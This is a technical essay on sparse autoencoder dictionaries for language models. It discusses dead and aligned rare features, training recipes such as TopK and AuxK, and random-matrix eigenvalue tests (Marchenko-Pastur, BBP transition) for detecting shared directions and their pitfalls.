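Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, link dead features to a milder imbalance of the same kind. They measured the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial variation. It was about 60% of the full dimension for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and about 90% for the other activations they studied. In a published set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead features.

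To fix this, they initialize the features inside the subspace that carries most of the variation. Combined with a version of Adam that doesn't update an inactive feature's running averages, this reduced dead features from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million features. They still consider the causal mechanism unresolved and mention training dynamics and competition between features as possible explanations. The whitening experiment on Evo1 supports competition, at least in the extreme case.

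The remedy for dead features can itself create a shared direction. Simon and colleagues tried it on Evo1 and got low death rates only when they confined the features to one or two dimensions. In one dimension, every feature starts as plus or minus the same vector. Early in training, such a dictionary would contain thousands of perfectly aligned features because of the initialisation.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) gives a more theoretical account. It starts from the ideal sparse code for an activation, which is the set of feature strengths that minimises the penalised loss for a fixed dictionary. When decoder vectors are very similar, a small change in the activation can switch this code abruptly from one set of features to another. A one-layer encoder can't follow such switches well, and the features it fails to activate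 get no gradient and starve.

They tested this on synthetic data in which each true direction combines its own component with one shared by all. Without the shared component, every design worked reasonably well. At an expected cosine of 0.9 between directions, over 95% of the features in a TopK dictionary died. In the design they propose, which adds a squared penalty and a separate penalty weight for each feature, about 41% died. The shared direction is in the data from the start and the deaths follow from it, so this account doesn't explain why dying features would become aligned when the true ones are not.

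The mean may also explain much of the result. Each synthetic activation combines 16 true directions. If all 16 coefficients were equal and positive, the directions' common components would add up to a constant offset with γ of about 12. For k = 16 and 1,024 features, the formulas of Simon and colleagues then give 96% dead by TopK and 36% dead by ReLU at the start of training, close to the reported 95% and 41%. The match could be a coincidence, because varying coefficients would lower γ and the reported figures come from trained dictionaries. Repeating the experiment with centred data would separate the two explanations.

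### What newer training recipes changed

Gao and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies of features in their 2024 dictionaries and saw a single hump. Their training method differed from the 2023 one in several ways. TopK replaced the penalty, each encoder vector started as a copy of its decoder vector, and an auxiliary loss called AuxK trained features that had been silent for 10 million tokens to reconstruct the remaining error. In their comparisons, AuxK and the matched starting vectors contributed most to preventing dead features, and only 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million were dead. They did not report which change removed the second hump.

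Their histogram is better evidence against a cluster like Nanda's than against one like the ultralow density hump of 2023. They counted firings over 15 million tokens, which is plenty to reveal the first kind, since most features in Nanda's cluster fired more than once in 32,000 tokens. The 2023 hump lay near one firing in 10 million tokens. A feature that rare would fire 1.5 times on average in their sample, and 22% of such features would not fire at all. AuxK also starts to act on features at about this frequency, so it may have emptied the range where the hump lay.

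In April 2024, Anthropic described a different training method, which left under 1% of features dead without resets or an auxiliary loss. It increases the penalty gradually over the first 5% of training, so features have time to become useful. It also lets decoder vectors vary in length and accounts for that length in the penalty, which the team considered the most important change. The encoder no longer subtracts b. The team wrote that the old method frequently produced "many nearly identical features" in large dictionaries.

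Without the subtraction, a neuron that stays near 0.01 sends the encoder 0.01 instead of perhaps −0.1. The smaller input reduces both the weight's gradient and its effect tenfold, so under plain gradient descent this process silences a feature about a hundred times more slowly. But the encoder now receives the whole mean, which kills features when γ is high. The two findings are compatible because language models mostly have a modest γ. Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead features on every language model they tried.

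Later remedies may themselves cause features to align. In January 2025, Anthropic added a small penalty on features that fail to fire, which gives them a gradient while they are inactive. On each token where a feature doesn't fire, this gradient adds a small multiple of the activation to its encoder vector. Over many tokens, these additions sum to a multiple of the mean activation, so all features that stay inactive for long drift towards the mean until they start to fire. The recipe also sets the biases so that every feature fires from the beginning, at a rate of 1% in a dictionary of a million, which should keep most features from being inactive long enough for the drift to matter.

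AuxK reduces the number of dead features more than it addresses what causes them. In Naihin and Stambler's experiments, 54–83% of the features in standard dictionaries were dead without AuxK, compared with about 0% with it. AuxK doesn't revive features that a large mean has silenced, because it applies ReLU before computing its own reconstruction. According to Simon and colleagues, it helps at moderate γ mainly by keeping features that have just lost the competition from falling below zero.

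Very rare features also persist under the newer recipes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that many apparently dead features in two variants of TopK still fired occasionally despite the auxiliary loss, especially when few features were active per token. These features could still get the occasional downward push that the idealised calculation assumes.

Near-duplicate features persist too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.97 with another feature's decoder vector. The researchers followed this up in one dictionary of about 262,000 features, where the nearest neighbour was dead in every case, over more than 250 million tokens. These pairs share a decoder direction, whereas the features in Nanda's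 cluster shared only an encoder direction.

Features that fire often can also lie along the same line. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. Gao and colleagues had earlier seen opposite decoder vectors among their most active features and suspected a training failure in which the second feature cancels unwanted firings of the first. The later paper's title implies that such features are not a training failure.

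## What would the feature vectors look like if they shared nothing?

Training, the mean of the activations and real structure in the data can all make dictionary features line up. To choose among these causes, a researcher first needs to know how much alignment unrelated features would show. The typical cosine between two unrelated vectors in d dimensions is 1/√d. For a group of thousands, random matrix theory gives the range of eigenvalues expected by chance, and an eigenvalue clearly outside that range rules out chance.

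### The null model

In the null model, m feature vectors w₁, …, w_m, each scaled to length one, point in independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions. (From here on, m is the number of vectors, not a mean.) Encoder vectors start out roughly like this, as in the calculations of Simon and colleagues, so the test compares a trained dictionary with an untrained one.

The second-moment matrix of the group is

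M = (d/m) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is d times the average squared cosine between v and the feature vectors. The factor d makes the eigenvalues average 1. If an eigenvalue is 3, the average squared cosine between its eigenvector and the feature vectors is three times what we would expect between random vectors and a direction fixed in advance.

Eigenvectors aren't fixed in advance, though. The top one is whichever direction happens to suit this particular set of vectors best, so its eigenvalue exceeds 1 even if the vectors are random. How far it exceeds 1 depends on the ratio c = d/m. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, cover in their chapter on principal component analysis, describes the limit in which d and m both grow while c stays fixed. The eigenvalues then fill the range from

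λ₋ = (1 − √c)² to λ₊ = (1 + √c)²

with density √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πcx). This range is the bulk. With 100 vectors per dimension it runs from 0.81 to 1.21, and with one vector per dimension from 0 to 4. If there are fewer vectors than dimensions, at least d − m further eigenvalues are exactly zero.

To derive the two edges, we rescale the vectors to length √d, so that each coordinate has variance 1, and stack them as the rows of an m-by-d table. Multiplying the table by a fixed unit vector gives a vector of m projections, whose length is about √m. If we instead choose the unit vector to fit the data, the possible lengths range from about √m − √d to about √m + √d. Squaring these two limits and dividing by m gives the edges.

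In a finite sample, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge. As *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the Tracy-Widom distribution describes these fluctuations. Their scale is

s = m^(−2/3) (1 + √c)(1 + 1/√c)^(1/3)

Nanda's cluster has 9,830 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so c is 0.208, the upper edge is 2.12 and s is 0.0047. Only about one in a hundred dictionaries of random vectors this size would have an eigenvalue above 2.13.

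### One direction added to the noise

The spiked covariance model, introduced by the statistician Iain Johnstone, adds a single preferred direction to the noise. In the form that Deshpande and Montanari (2016), in *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding*, use, each vector is

xᵢ = √t uᵢ v + zᵢ

Here zᵢ is noise with variance 1 in every direction, v is the hidden direction, and uᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The true variance is 1 + t along v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to v, so t is the strength of the spike.

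It would be natural to expect the top eigenvalue to equal 1 + t and to become visible once 1 + t passes the upper edge. In fact it sits higher than 1 + t and becomes visible earlier. The exact behaviour is called the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché transition, after three of the mathematicians who worked it out. As Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, summarise it, an outlier eigenvalue appears only if t exceeds √c. In the present notation, the outlier then lies at

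λ = (1 + t)(1 + c/t)

and the squared cosine between its eigenvector and v, called the squared overlap, is

(1 − c/t²) / (1 + c/t)

If t is at or below √c, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the bulk and its eigenvector is nearly orthogonal to v.

Suppose there are four vectors per dimension, so c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 and the upper edge of the bulk is 2.25. A spike of strength 1 gives an outlier eigenvalue at 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, even though the true variance of 2 lies inside the bulk. The squared overlap is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, so the eigenvector has a cosine of 0.77 with the true direction v. A spike of strength 0.3 is below the threshold, so the top eigenvalue stays at about 2.25, as it would without a spike, and its eigenvector contains essentially no information about v.

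The outlier lies above 1 + t because of chance correlations. In a finite sample, the coordinate along v has a small nonzero covariance with each noise coordinate, and the square of this covariance averages (1 + t)/m. Each covariance raises the larger of the two variances by roughly its square divided by the gap between them, which is t. Summing these increases over about d noise coordinates gives c(1 + t)/t, and adding that to 1 + t gives the formula. This shortcut treats every noise eigenvalue as exactly 1, but the full calculation with the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the same position.

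The threshold follows from the same formula for the eigenvalue's position, which expands to 1 + c + t + c/t. As the spike weakens, t shrinks and the noise term, c/t, grows. Their sum is smallest at t = √c, where the position equals (1 + √c)², the edge of the bulk. When t is below √c, the equation for an eigenvalue outside the bulk has no solution. For example, at t = 0.3 the formula gives 2.38, but there is no eigenvalue there.

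If the true variance along v, 1 + t, increases by 1%, only the eigenvector's component along v contributes to the change in the outlier λ, which grows by 1% times the squared overlap. The squared overlap is therefore the relative change in λ divided by the relative change in 1 + t, and differentiating the position formula gives the expression above. At the threshold, λ is at its minimum and its derivative with respect to t is zero, so the overlap is zero.

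### The test applied to Nanda's cluster

To use these formulas on feature vectors, the strength t has to be expressed as a cosine. Suppose each feature vector is r times a common direction v plus a random remainder, so that its average cosine with v is r. The average squared cosine with v is then about r² + 1/d. Multiplying by d gives 1 + dr², so t is about dr². The condition t > √c becomes

r > (dm)^(−1/4)

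For Nanda's cluster, the threshold is a common cosine of 0.015. That is below the typical 0.022 for two random vectors, so the test can detect a shared direction that is too weak to notice in any single vector. This is how the predictions change with r:

| Common cosine r | Spike strength t | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.12 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 2.28 | 0.55 |
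| 0.05 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 0.95 |

Nanda reported that 97.5% of the rare features have a cosine above 0.95 with the average. This gives a lower bound on the top eigenvalue without any model of the noise, because the top eigenvalue is at least vᵀMv for any direction v. Taking v along the average gives at least 2,048 × 0.975 × 0.95², or about 1,800. The edge of the bulk is 2.12 and the largest value that 2,048 dimensions allow is 2,048, so chance can't explain the result.

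Such a large outlier also lowers the threshold for detecting other shared directions. The eigenvalues must add up to 2,048, so the other 2,047 sum to at most 246 and average no more than 0.12. If what is left of each vector after removing the first direction is random, the bulk of these eigenvalues ends near 0.25 instead of 2.12. A second shared direction with an eigenvalue of 1 would then be well above the real bulk, but the original test would miss it because 1 is below 2.12. To search for one, a researcher should remove the first direction from every vector, rescale what is left to length one and run the test again.

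You also can't tell from an outlier how many features produce it. If k of the vectors are identical and the rest are random, a similar calculation gives the outlier an eigenvalue of kc + k/(k − 1), provided that k exceeds 1 + 1/√c. In a group the size of Nanda's, k must exceed 3.2, so four identical vectors among 9,830 are enough to produce an outlier, with an eigenvalue of 2.17. Projecting each feature vector onto the top eigenvector shows whether the outlier comes from four features or thousands.

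A single pair of duplicates, however, leaves no outlier. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found near-duplicate decoder vectors with a different check, which compares each feature with its nearest neighbour. This check can find a single copied vector but would miss thousands of vectors with a common cosine of 0.02.

### Directions too weak to leave an outlier

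A hidden direction can exist even when no outlier appears. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models* (Li, 2025) explains that no statistical test can reliably detect a spike below the threshold if the hidden direction spreads over all coordinates in certain standard ways, but some tests can if it lies on only a few coordinates.

This exception is relevant because Anthropic traced its own clusters to a small number of weakly active neurons. In a group the size of Nanda's, a spike of strength 0.4 would be below the threshold of 0.46. If it were spread evenly over all 2,048 neurons, it would raise each diagonal entry of M by only 0.0002. If it were concentrated evenly on five neurons, it would raise their entries from 1 to 1.08. Random variation gives a diagonal entry a standard deviation of about 0.014, so those five entries would be more than five standard deviations above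 1. Johnstone and Lu's diagonal thresholding method is based on looking for such large entries. Feldman and colleagues analyse more powerful variants that also use the off-diagonal entries and can work when the direction involves on the order of √m coordinates, or about 100 neurons here.

A second dictionary can also help. Li studies pairs of data sets whose hidden directions are correlated. If both spikes have strength t and their directions have cosine ρ, a joint method succeeds once t exceeds √(c/(1 + ρ²)). With Nanda's value of c and the 0.96 cosine between the two seeds' directions, the threshold would fall from 0.46 to 0.33.

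### Second moments and averages

Nanda found the shared direction by averaging the encoder vectors. If all the vectors lean the same way, averaging is more sensitive than the eigenvalue test. The average of m random unit vectors has an expected squared length of 1/m, with a standard deviation of √(2/d)/m. If each vector has a cosine of r with the shared direction, the expected squared length increases by r². For a group of this size, r = 0.003 puts the squared length three standard deviations above chance, while the eigenvalue test requires an r five times as large.

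Averaging fails when vectors point in opposite directions, because they cancel. If half of the rare features had pointed along v and half along −v, their average would have been a short vector in a random direction, and nearly all the features would have had cosines close to zero with it. The second-moment matrix would have been almost unchanged, because wwᵀ is the same for w and −w, and its top eigenvalue would still have been about 1,800.

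Opposite pairs occur in real dictionaries, for example among the very active features in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. The standard spiked model is also of this kind, since its coefficients uᵢ are negative as often as positive.

The drawback is that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so Deshpande and Montanari measure error only up to a sign flip. The sign matters for a dictionary because an encoder vector w and its opposite −w respond to opposite inputs. A researcher can recover the sign by counting how many feature vectors project positively onto the eigenvector and how many project negatively. In Nanda's cluster, at least 97.5% of the projections have the same sign.

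### Rejecting chance does not identify a cause

The cluster therefore fails the chance test by a factor of several hundred, but the best available explanation is still that it was an artifact of training. The null model assumes that the vectors are independent and that they have no preferred direction. An eigenvalue of 1,800 shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not whether the cause is a model feature, a sparsity penalty that pushes thousands of useless features towards the same quiet neurons, or encoder vectors that follow the mean activation.

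Outliers don't always indicate task-relevant structure, although *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* describes them as in practice indicating "structured, task-relevant directions". Demir and Doğan (2026) give a clear counterexample in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*. They trained two-layer networks on random inputs that varied equally in all directions, with a target that depended on only one direction. They then removed that direction from the first-layer weights, so the remaining weights carried no signal about the target.

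With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the eigenvalue bulk of the remaining weights initially ended at 4, the value the formula gives for c = 1. After training, their largest eigenvalue averaged 63.3 across five seeds. It grew because each training step changes every neuron's weights along the same input, by an amount specific to that neuron. Part of the pattern of these amounts persists from step to step, so the changes build up into a common component. In simulations, the networks generalised better when Demir and Doğan froze the directions of these leftover weights. The outliers were real properties of the trained weights but did nothing useful for the task. These networks aren't sparse autoencoders, so the experiment doesn't explain Nanda's cluster, but it shows that ordinary training can create an outlier where there is no signal.

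Genuine features can also share a direction. In the synthetic data of Chaudhry and colleagues, each true direction has an independent part and a shared part, in the proportions √(1 − ρ) and √ρ. This is the common-cosine model again, with r = √ρ. The data have 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, so the bulk ends at 2.25. At ρ = 0.9, r is 0.95 and the largest eigenvalue is about 230. All of these vectors are genuine features of the data by construction, yet they are as tightly aligned as Nanda's encoder vectors, so the eigenvalue test would give the same result for both groups.

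### The decoder vectors

We can run the same test on these features' decoder vectors. Since m and d haven't changed, the bulk again ends at 2.12. If the decoder vectors are random, their best single direction accounts for 2.12 of a total of 2,048, or 0.1%.

Nanda and Anthropic both described the decoder vectors as scattered, but neither gave an eigenvalue. A direction that held just one percent of the variance would have an eigenvalue of about 20, nearly ten times the edge, and a common cosine of about 0.1. The published descriptions rule out a decoder cluster anywhere near as tight as the encoder one, but they don't rule out a weak one. Anyone who checks should first rescale the decoder vectors to length one, because Nanda's bug let their lengths drift.

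The features in the other 40% of the dictionary fire more often. A reader of Nanda's post calculated that the cosines between their decoder vectors had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, whereas random vectors would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.0005. The group has about 6,550 vectors, so the squared length of their average is about 0.00275. Their average squared cosine with the direction of that average is at least as large, so the top eigenvalue is at least 5.6, which is above the end of the bulk for this group, at 2.43.

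So the decoder vectors of the useful features differ from chance, while those of the useless ones apparently don't. The reader had no explanation for the difference, which remained after leaving out features concentrated on a few neurons. GELU outputs are mostly positive or close to zero, and this may tilt all the useful decoder vectors slightly in the same direction. The difference would then reflect another simple statistic of the activations. Either way, agreement with the null model is not a sign of quality.

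### An encoder outlier without a decoder outlier

Comparing the encoder and decoder spectra of the rare features is more informative than looking at either one alone. The constant offset in the inputs can align the encoder vectors of useless features. But training moves their decoder vectors along the reconstruction error, which has no comparable offset because training adjusts the common vector b to remove any constant error. The decoder vectors therefore have no shared direction to move towards.

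If the rare features all detected one model feature that the rest of the dictionary had missed, the leftover error would contain that feature's direction every time they fired. Their decoder vectors would turn towards it, and both spectra would have an outlier. An outlier in the encoder spectrum alone suggests that the features share a condition for firing, or for staying silent, but add no shared content to the reconstruction.

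Such a pattern could be genuine if many different model features occurred only in one unusual kind of text. Their encoder vectors might share a component that detects this kind of text, while their decoder vectors represent different things. The encoder vectors would also need components that distinguish the features from one another. At a cosine of 0.95, about a tenth of each vector's squared length is left for those components.

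After removing the shared direction, a researcher could compare each feature's remaining encoder vector with its decoder vector. If the features detect different things and reconstruct them, the cosine between the two vectors should tend to be positive. If training has only suppressed useless features, the cosines should scatter around zero. The existing evidence favours the second possibility, since the dot products between the full encoder and decoder vectors are positive for some rare features and negative for others.

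An outlier only in the decoder spectrum would suggest that the features fire on different inputs but add something similar to the reconstruction. This could happen if they jointly reconstruct a constant offset. If both spectra have an outlier, a common model feature becomes a more plausible explanation, but so does the mean activation, because features can both respond to it and help reconstruct it.

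### The closest published tests

Nobody appears to have published this eigenvalue test for rare dictionary features, or for encoder vectors of any kind. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest equivalent in *The Geometry of Concepts*, on whole dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Their null hypothesis was that the feature vectors came from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions, in which case they expected the eigenvalues to be roughly uniform or to follow a Marchenko-Pastur distribution. Instead, the eigenvalues fell off as a power law. The exponent was −0.47 at layer 12, which makes the hundredth eigenvalue about a ninth of the first, and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24.

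The result doesn't reveal much about rare clusters, because Li and colleagues analysed all features together and measured spread around the average, which hides most of a shared direction. In a separate analysis, they ranked the features of one dictionary by firing frequency, and the third at one end of the ranking leaned more towards the directions in which the activations vary most. They left open why any of this structure forms.

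*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the analysis on the decoder vectors of three TopK dictionaries and again finds power laws, with exponents from −0.54 to −0.72. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) comes closer to testing subgroups. It examines the singular values of parts of the decoder matrix, but groups features by whether they reappear when training with another seed, not by how often they fire. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs, which are synthetic stand-ins for the real variables, to limit the share of false discoveries among selected features. This method tests features individually and doesn't address why a group of them points the same way.

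The power laws suggest that future tests could also compare rare features with ordinary ones. If a dictionary's ordinary features are unevenly spread, almost any large group of them may exceed the Marchenko-Pastur edge. A researcher with a cluster of 1,000 rare features could compare its top eigenvalue with those of many random samples of 1,000 ordinary features from the same dictionary. This would show whether the rare features are more aligned than is normal for that dictionary, which the theoretical edge alone can't establish.

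## When does the eigenvalue test give the wrong answer?

A shared direction in the dictionary might match a direction along which the model's activations vary more than they would from noise alone. We can check by running the eigenvalue test on the activation cloud, with one point per token, instead of the dictionary cloud. But on activations, the test can miss directions that the model uses, especially rarely used ones, and it can report outliers that correspond to no model feature.

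### Rare features leave no outlier

Suppose each token's activation is noise with variance s² in each of d dimensions, and a model feature adds a vector of length a along a unit direction v on a fraction p of the tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the feature adds pa² to the variance along v. In units of the noise variance, this is a spike of strength

t = pa²/s²

and with n tokens the detection threshold is √(d/n).

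For Nanda's 2,048 neurons and 2 billion tokens, the threshold is 0.00101. A feature with a = 10s, ten times the noise along its own direction, produces an outlier eigenvalue only if it fires on more than about 1 token in 100,000. If it fires once in a million tokens, its strength is 0.0001, about a tenth of the threshold.

Yet the same feature is easy to recover if we know which 2,000 of the 2 billion tokens it fires on. Averaging the activations on those tokens keeps the signal at 10s and shrinks the noise to a total length of about 1.01s, so the average has a cosine of 0.995 with v. An encoder vector along v with a threshold of 5.5s would fire on practically all 2,000 tokens and on only about 38 others.

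The eigenvalue test does much worse than averaging because it mixes the few tokens where the feature fires with all the rest. At this sample size, an outlier appears only once the feature has fired about 20,000 times, whereas averaging reaches a cosine of 0.7 with about 20 firings. More data helps slowly. The rarest detectable frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting the one-in-a-million feature would take about 200 billion tokens.

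The outlier is even harder to detect in real layers. With 2 billion tokens, the noise bulk runs only from 0.998 to 1.002. Most of Nanda's rare features fired on at least 1 token in 32,000, and a model feature with that frequency and a = 10s would put an outlier at 1.0034. A researcher could see it only if the noise variance differed between directions by no more than a fraction of a percent. Nanda found that his direction was unrelated to the main directions of variation in the activations, but a rare model feature would have given the same result. A missing outlier is therefore no evidence that a shared direction is an artifact.

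### Sparse methods below the threshold

As with feature vectors, some methods can find a direction below the threshold if it involves only a few neurons. Deshpande and Montanari analyse one such method, covariance thresholding. It subtracts the noise variance from the diagonal of the covariance matrix, sets entries smaller in magnitude than a cutoff proportional to 1/√n to zero, and moves the others towards zero by the cutoff. The top eigenvector of the resulting matrix estimates the direction, and the algorithm uses a second batch of data to identify which neurons belong to it. This works because noise produces entries of size about 1/√n everywhere, while a direction of strength t spread evenly over k neurons contributes to only k² entries, each by t/k.

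For example, a feature with a = 10s that fires on 1 token in 200,000 has half the strength needed for the ordinary test to detect it. If its direction lies on four neurons, the covariance of each pair is 5.6 times the sampling error. Among the layer's 2.1 million pairs, chance produces one entry that large in about one matrix out of twenty, so six such entries among the same four neurons would stand out. If the direction is spread over all 2,048 neurons, each entry rises by a hundredth of the sampling error.

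An exhaustive search over all sets of k neurons needs the least data, on the order of k log d samples, but its running time grows like dᵏ. There are about 300 trillion ways to choose five neurons out of 2,048, and about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten. Covariance thresholding is fast but needs on the order of k² samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Deshpande and Montanari cite evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better, based on the conjectured difficulty of the planted clique problem (finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network). With n samples, the direction is therefore identifiable in principle but probably not by any fast method when k lies between roughly √n and n/log d. This gap doesn't matter with billions of tokens, because √n is larger than the number of neurons. It could matter for a sample of a few thousand tokens on which some cluster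 fires.

In *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026) extend the theory to symmetric matrices in which most entries of both the signal and the noise are zero. They prove that the usual transition still occurs as long as the signal's support keeps growing with the matrix and the noise isn't too sparse. In a follow-up, *Distinguishability and Recovery for a Doubly Sparse Spiked Wigner Model* (2026), they give a thresholding method with an adjustable search size that can also work below the spectral threshold. The method needs less searching when the signal is sparser. When the noise leaves many entries unchanged, they can also find the signal by looking for exactly repeated values, but this doesn't work for activation covariances because sampling error affects every entry.

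All these methods exploit a direction that is sparse over neurons, whereas a rare feature is sparse over tokens. No covariance-based method is likely to detect the one-in-a-million feature. Even someone who knew v in advance would see the variance along v rise by only about three times the sampling error, and a search through thousands of candidate directions would turn up chance deviations of that size. The feature can be recognized by the few tokens with very large projections onto v, but the covariance matrix doesn't record individual projections.

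### What an autoencoder can recover

Sparse autoencoders can use those large projections because ReLU outputs zero for every token below a feature's threshold. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved a recovery guarantee for a training method that drops the sparsity penalty and sets each dictionary feature's bias so that the feature fires at a chosen frequency. They assume that each activation is a noiseless sum of a few model features with positive coefficients.

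In the simplified version they analyse, each training step moves a feature's weight vector towards the sum of the inputs on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. Training therefore repeats the averaging calculation above. A slightly better direction selects slightly better tokens, and averaging those tokens improves the direction again. If the dictionary is wide enough and the model features rarely occur together, the cosine between each model feature and some dictionary feature approaches 1.

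For a model feature that occurs with frequency f, the target frequency must be above f and below both d·f and a power of f that depends on the coefficients. In the simulations, each activation combined three features of equal strength, for which the power is f^(2/3). In 2,048 dimensions, a one-in-a-million feature would then need a target between one in a million and one in 10,000. These numbers are only a guide because the bounds are asymptotic, but they show that a dictionary feature for a rare model feature has to fire rarely itself, so its low firing frequency isn't evidence that it's an artifact.

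The guarantee doesn't cover a mixture of common and very rare features, because it requires all model features to occur about equally often, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues tested such mixtures by making half of their synthetic features rarer. With a single target frequency, recovery dropped sharply once the rarer features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With several groups of dictionary features, each with its own target frequency, the method still recovered a good part of the rarer features when this ratio was below 0.1.

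Features in real dictionaries fire at very different rates. In the three dictionaries that *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* examines, firing frequencies roughly follow a power law through the middle of the range and fall even faster among the rarest features. A cluster of useless rare features therefore doesn't show that the layer has no rare model features left to find, because the autoencoder may have failed to learn them.

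### Many features at once

The standard threshold assumes a handful of spikes in a large space. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, worked out what happens when the number of equally strong signals grows in proportion to the dimension. If there are many more tokens than neurons, their result for a small proportion ρ of signals to dimensions reduces to

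threshold ≈ √(d/n) · (1 + 1.5 ρ^(1/3))

The cube root makes the threshold rise quickly at first. Twenty equally strong features in 2,048 dimensions raise it by about a third, which moves the limit in the earlier example from 1 in 100,000 tokens to about 1 in 75,000. Once the signals are strong enough to separate, they form a second continuous band of eigenvalues next to the noise. An eigenvector in that band doesn't correspond to a single feature, because equally strong features can mix freely.

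Forner and colleagues allow no more signals than dimensions, but superposition gives a layer more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has no noise and 131,072 equally strong features, which fire independently and equally often and point in random directions. After centring, the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix follow the Marchenko-Pastur law and lie between 0.77 and 1.27 times their average. Someone who looked only at the shape of the spectrum would mistake all of it for noise. Comparing it with the noise edge for 2 billion tokens, 1.002, would also mislead, because nearly half of the 2,048 eigenvalues would count as outliers even though every eigenvector would be a mixture of thousands of features.

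### Outliers that are not features

A non-zero mean produces an outlier eigenvalue by itself. If the mean is γ times as long as the vector of standard deviations, it adds dγ² to the eigenvalue in its direction. With d = 2,048 neurons and γ = 0.1, the eigenvalue is about 21. At 2 billion tokens, a γ of 0.0007 is enough to pass the threshold.

Subtracting the overall mean solves this only if every part of the sample has the same mean. Python code makes up a fifth of Nanda's training text. If the average activations on the code and on the web pages differ by a vector of length δ, centring leaves an extra variance of 0.16δ² along that vector. At his sample size, a δ of just 0.08s is enough to cause an outlier. The outlier would be real, but it would reflect only the difference between code and web pages.

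Unequal variances are a more widespread problem, because the Marchenko-Pastur edge assumes that noise has the same variance in every direction. Decoder vectors can have power-law spectra, and *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a range of exponents that includes −0.6. With that exponent and 16,384 decoder vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the first eigenvalue is about 40 times the average, and about 170 eigenvalues lie above the Marchenko-Pastur edge of 1.83 times the average. They decrease smoothly, with no gap between structured directions and the rest. A researcher who counted outliers would report about 170 shared directions, even though the spectrum is evidence only that the vectors are unevenly spread.

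Even a single token can raise an eigenvalue above the threshold. A token whose activation has length L adds L²/n to the variance along its own direction, which is enough when L is more than (n/d)^(1/4) times the typical length. For a sample of n = 1,000,000 tokens from a layer of d = 2,048 neurons, that factor is 4.7.

Language models regularly exceed this. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a small number of tokens have "massive activations", often several orders of magnitude above the typical scale. If one coordinate of one token is 1,000 times the usual size, the token's whole vector is about 22 times the typical length, and that token alone doubles the variance along its direction in a sample of a million tokens. Such tokens also tend to point in the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer, after which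 their direction stays stable. If 1,000 tokens in the sample share a direction, each needs a component along it of only 0.15 times the typical length for them to produce an outlier together.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention from other tokens regardless of their meaning. An attention head's weights for each token must add up to one, so when nothing in the text is relevant, the head still has to put weight on some token, often the first. The sink's contribution then appears in the head's output at many positions. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, looked for this effect in a one-billion-parameter Qwen language model, using 16 passages of 512 tokens. They centred each coordinate, scaled it to equal variance and computed a token-by-token matrix of how the outputs vary together. This matrix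 has the same non-zero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, as the usual neuron-by-neuron one.

The leading eigenvector was often close to the pattern of attention paid to the sinks, much closer than expected by chance. The model also has a gate, which multiplies each coordinate of the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1. After the gate, both the outliers and their alignment with the sinks were much weaker. Attention sinks are part of how the model computes, not measurement errors, but anyone looking for a topic or concept behind the leading direction would be misled. Centring or rescaling the neurons would not have prevented this.

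### Outliers that survive shuffling

Weight matrices provide a stranger example. In *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for up to 10 million steps. The network first memorised the images and much later learned to classify new ones, a pattern known as grokking. Later still, its accuracy fell to about 50% on new images but stayed near 100% on the training images.

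Prakash and Martin then randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any direction that the rows share, so they expected a Marchenko-Pastur bulk without outliers. Before the decline, they found few or no outliers. At a checkpoint during the decline, the shuffled matrices had an average total of 38.2 outliers, which they call correlation traps. Subtracting each layer's mean left 36.4. Setting the largest weights in each layer to zero, one weight per trap, left 22.8.

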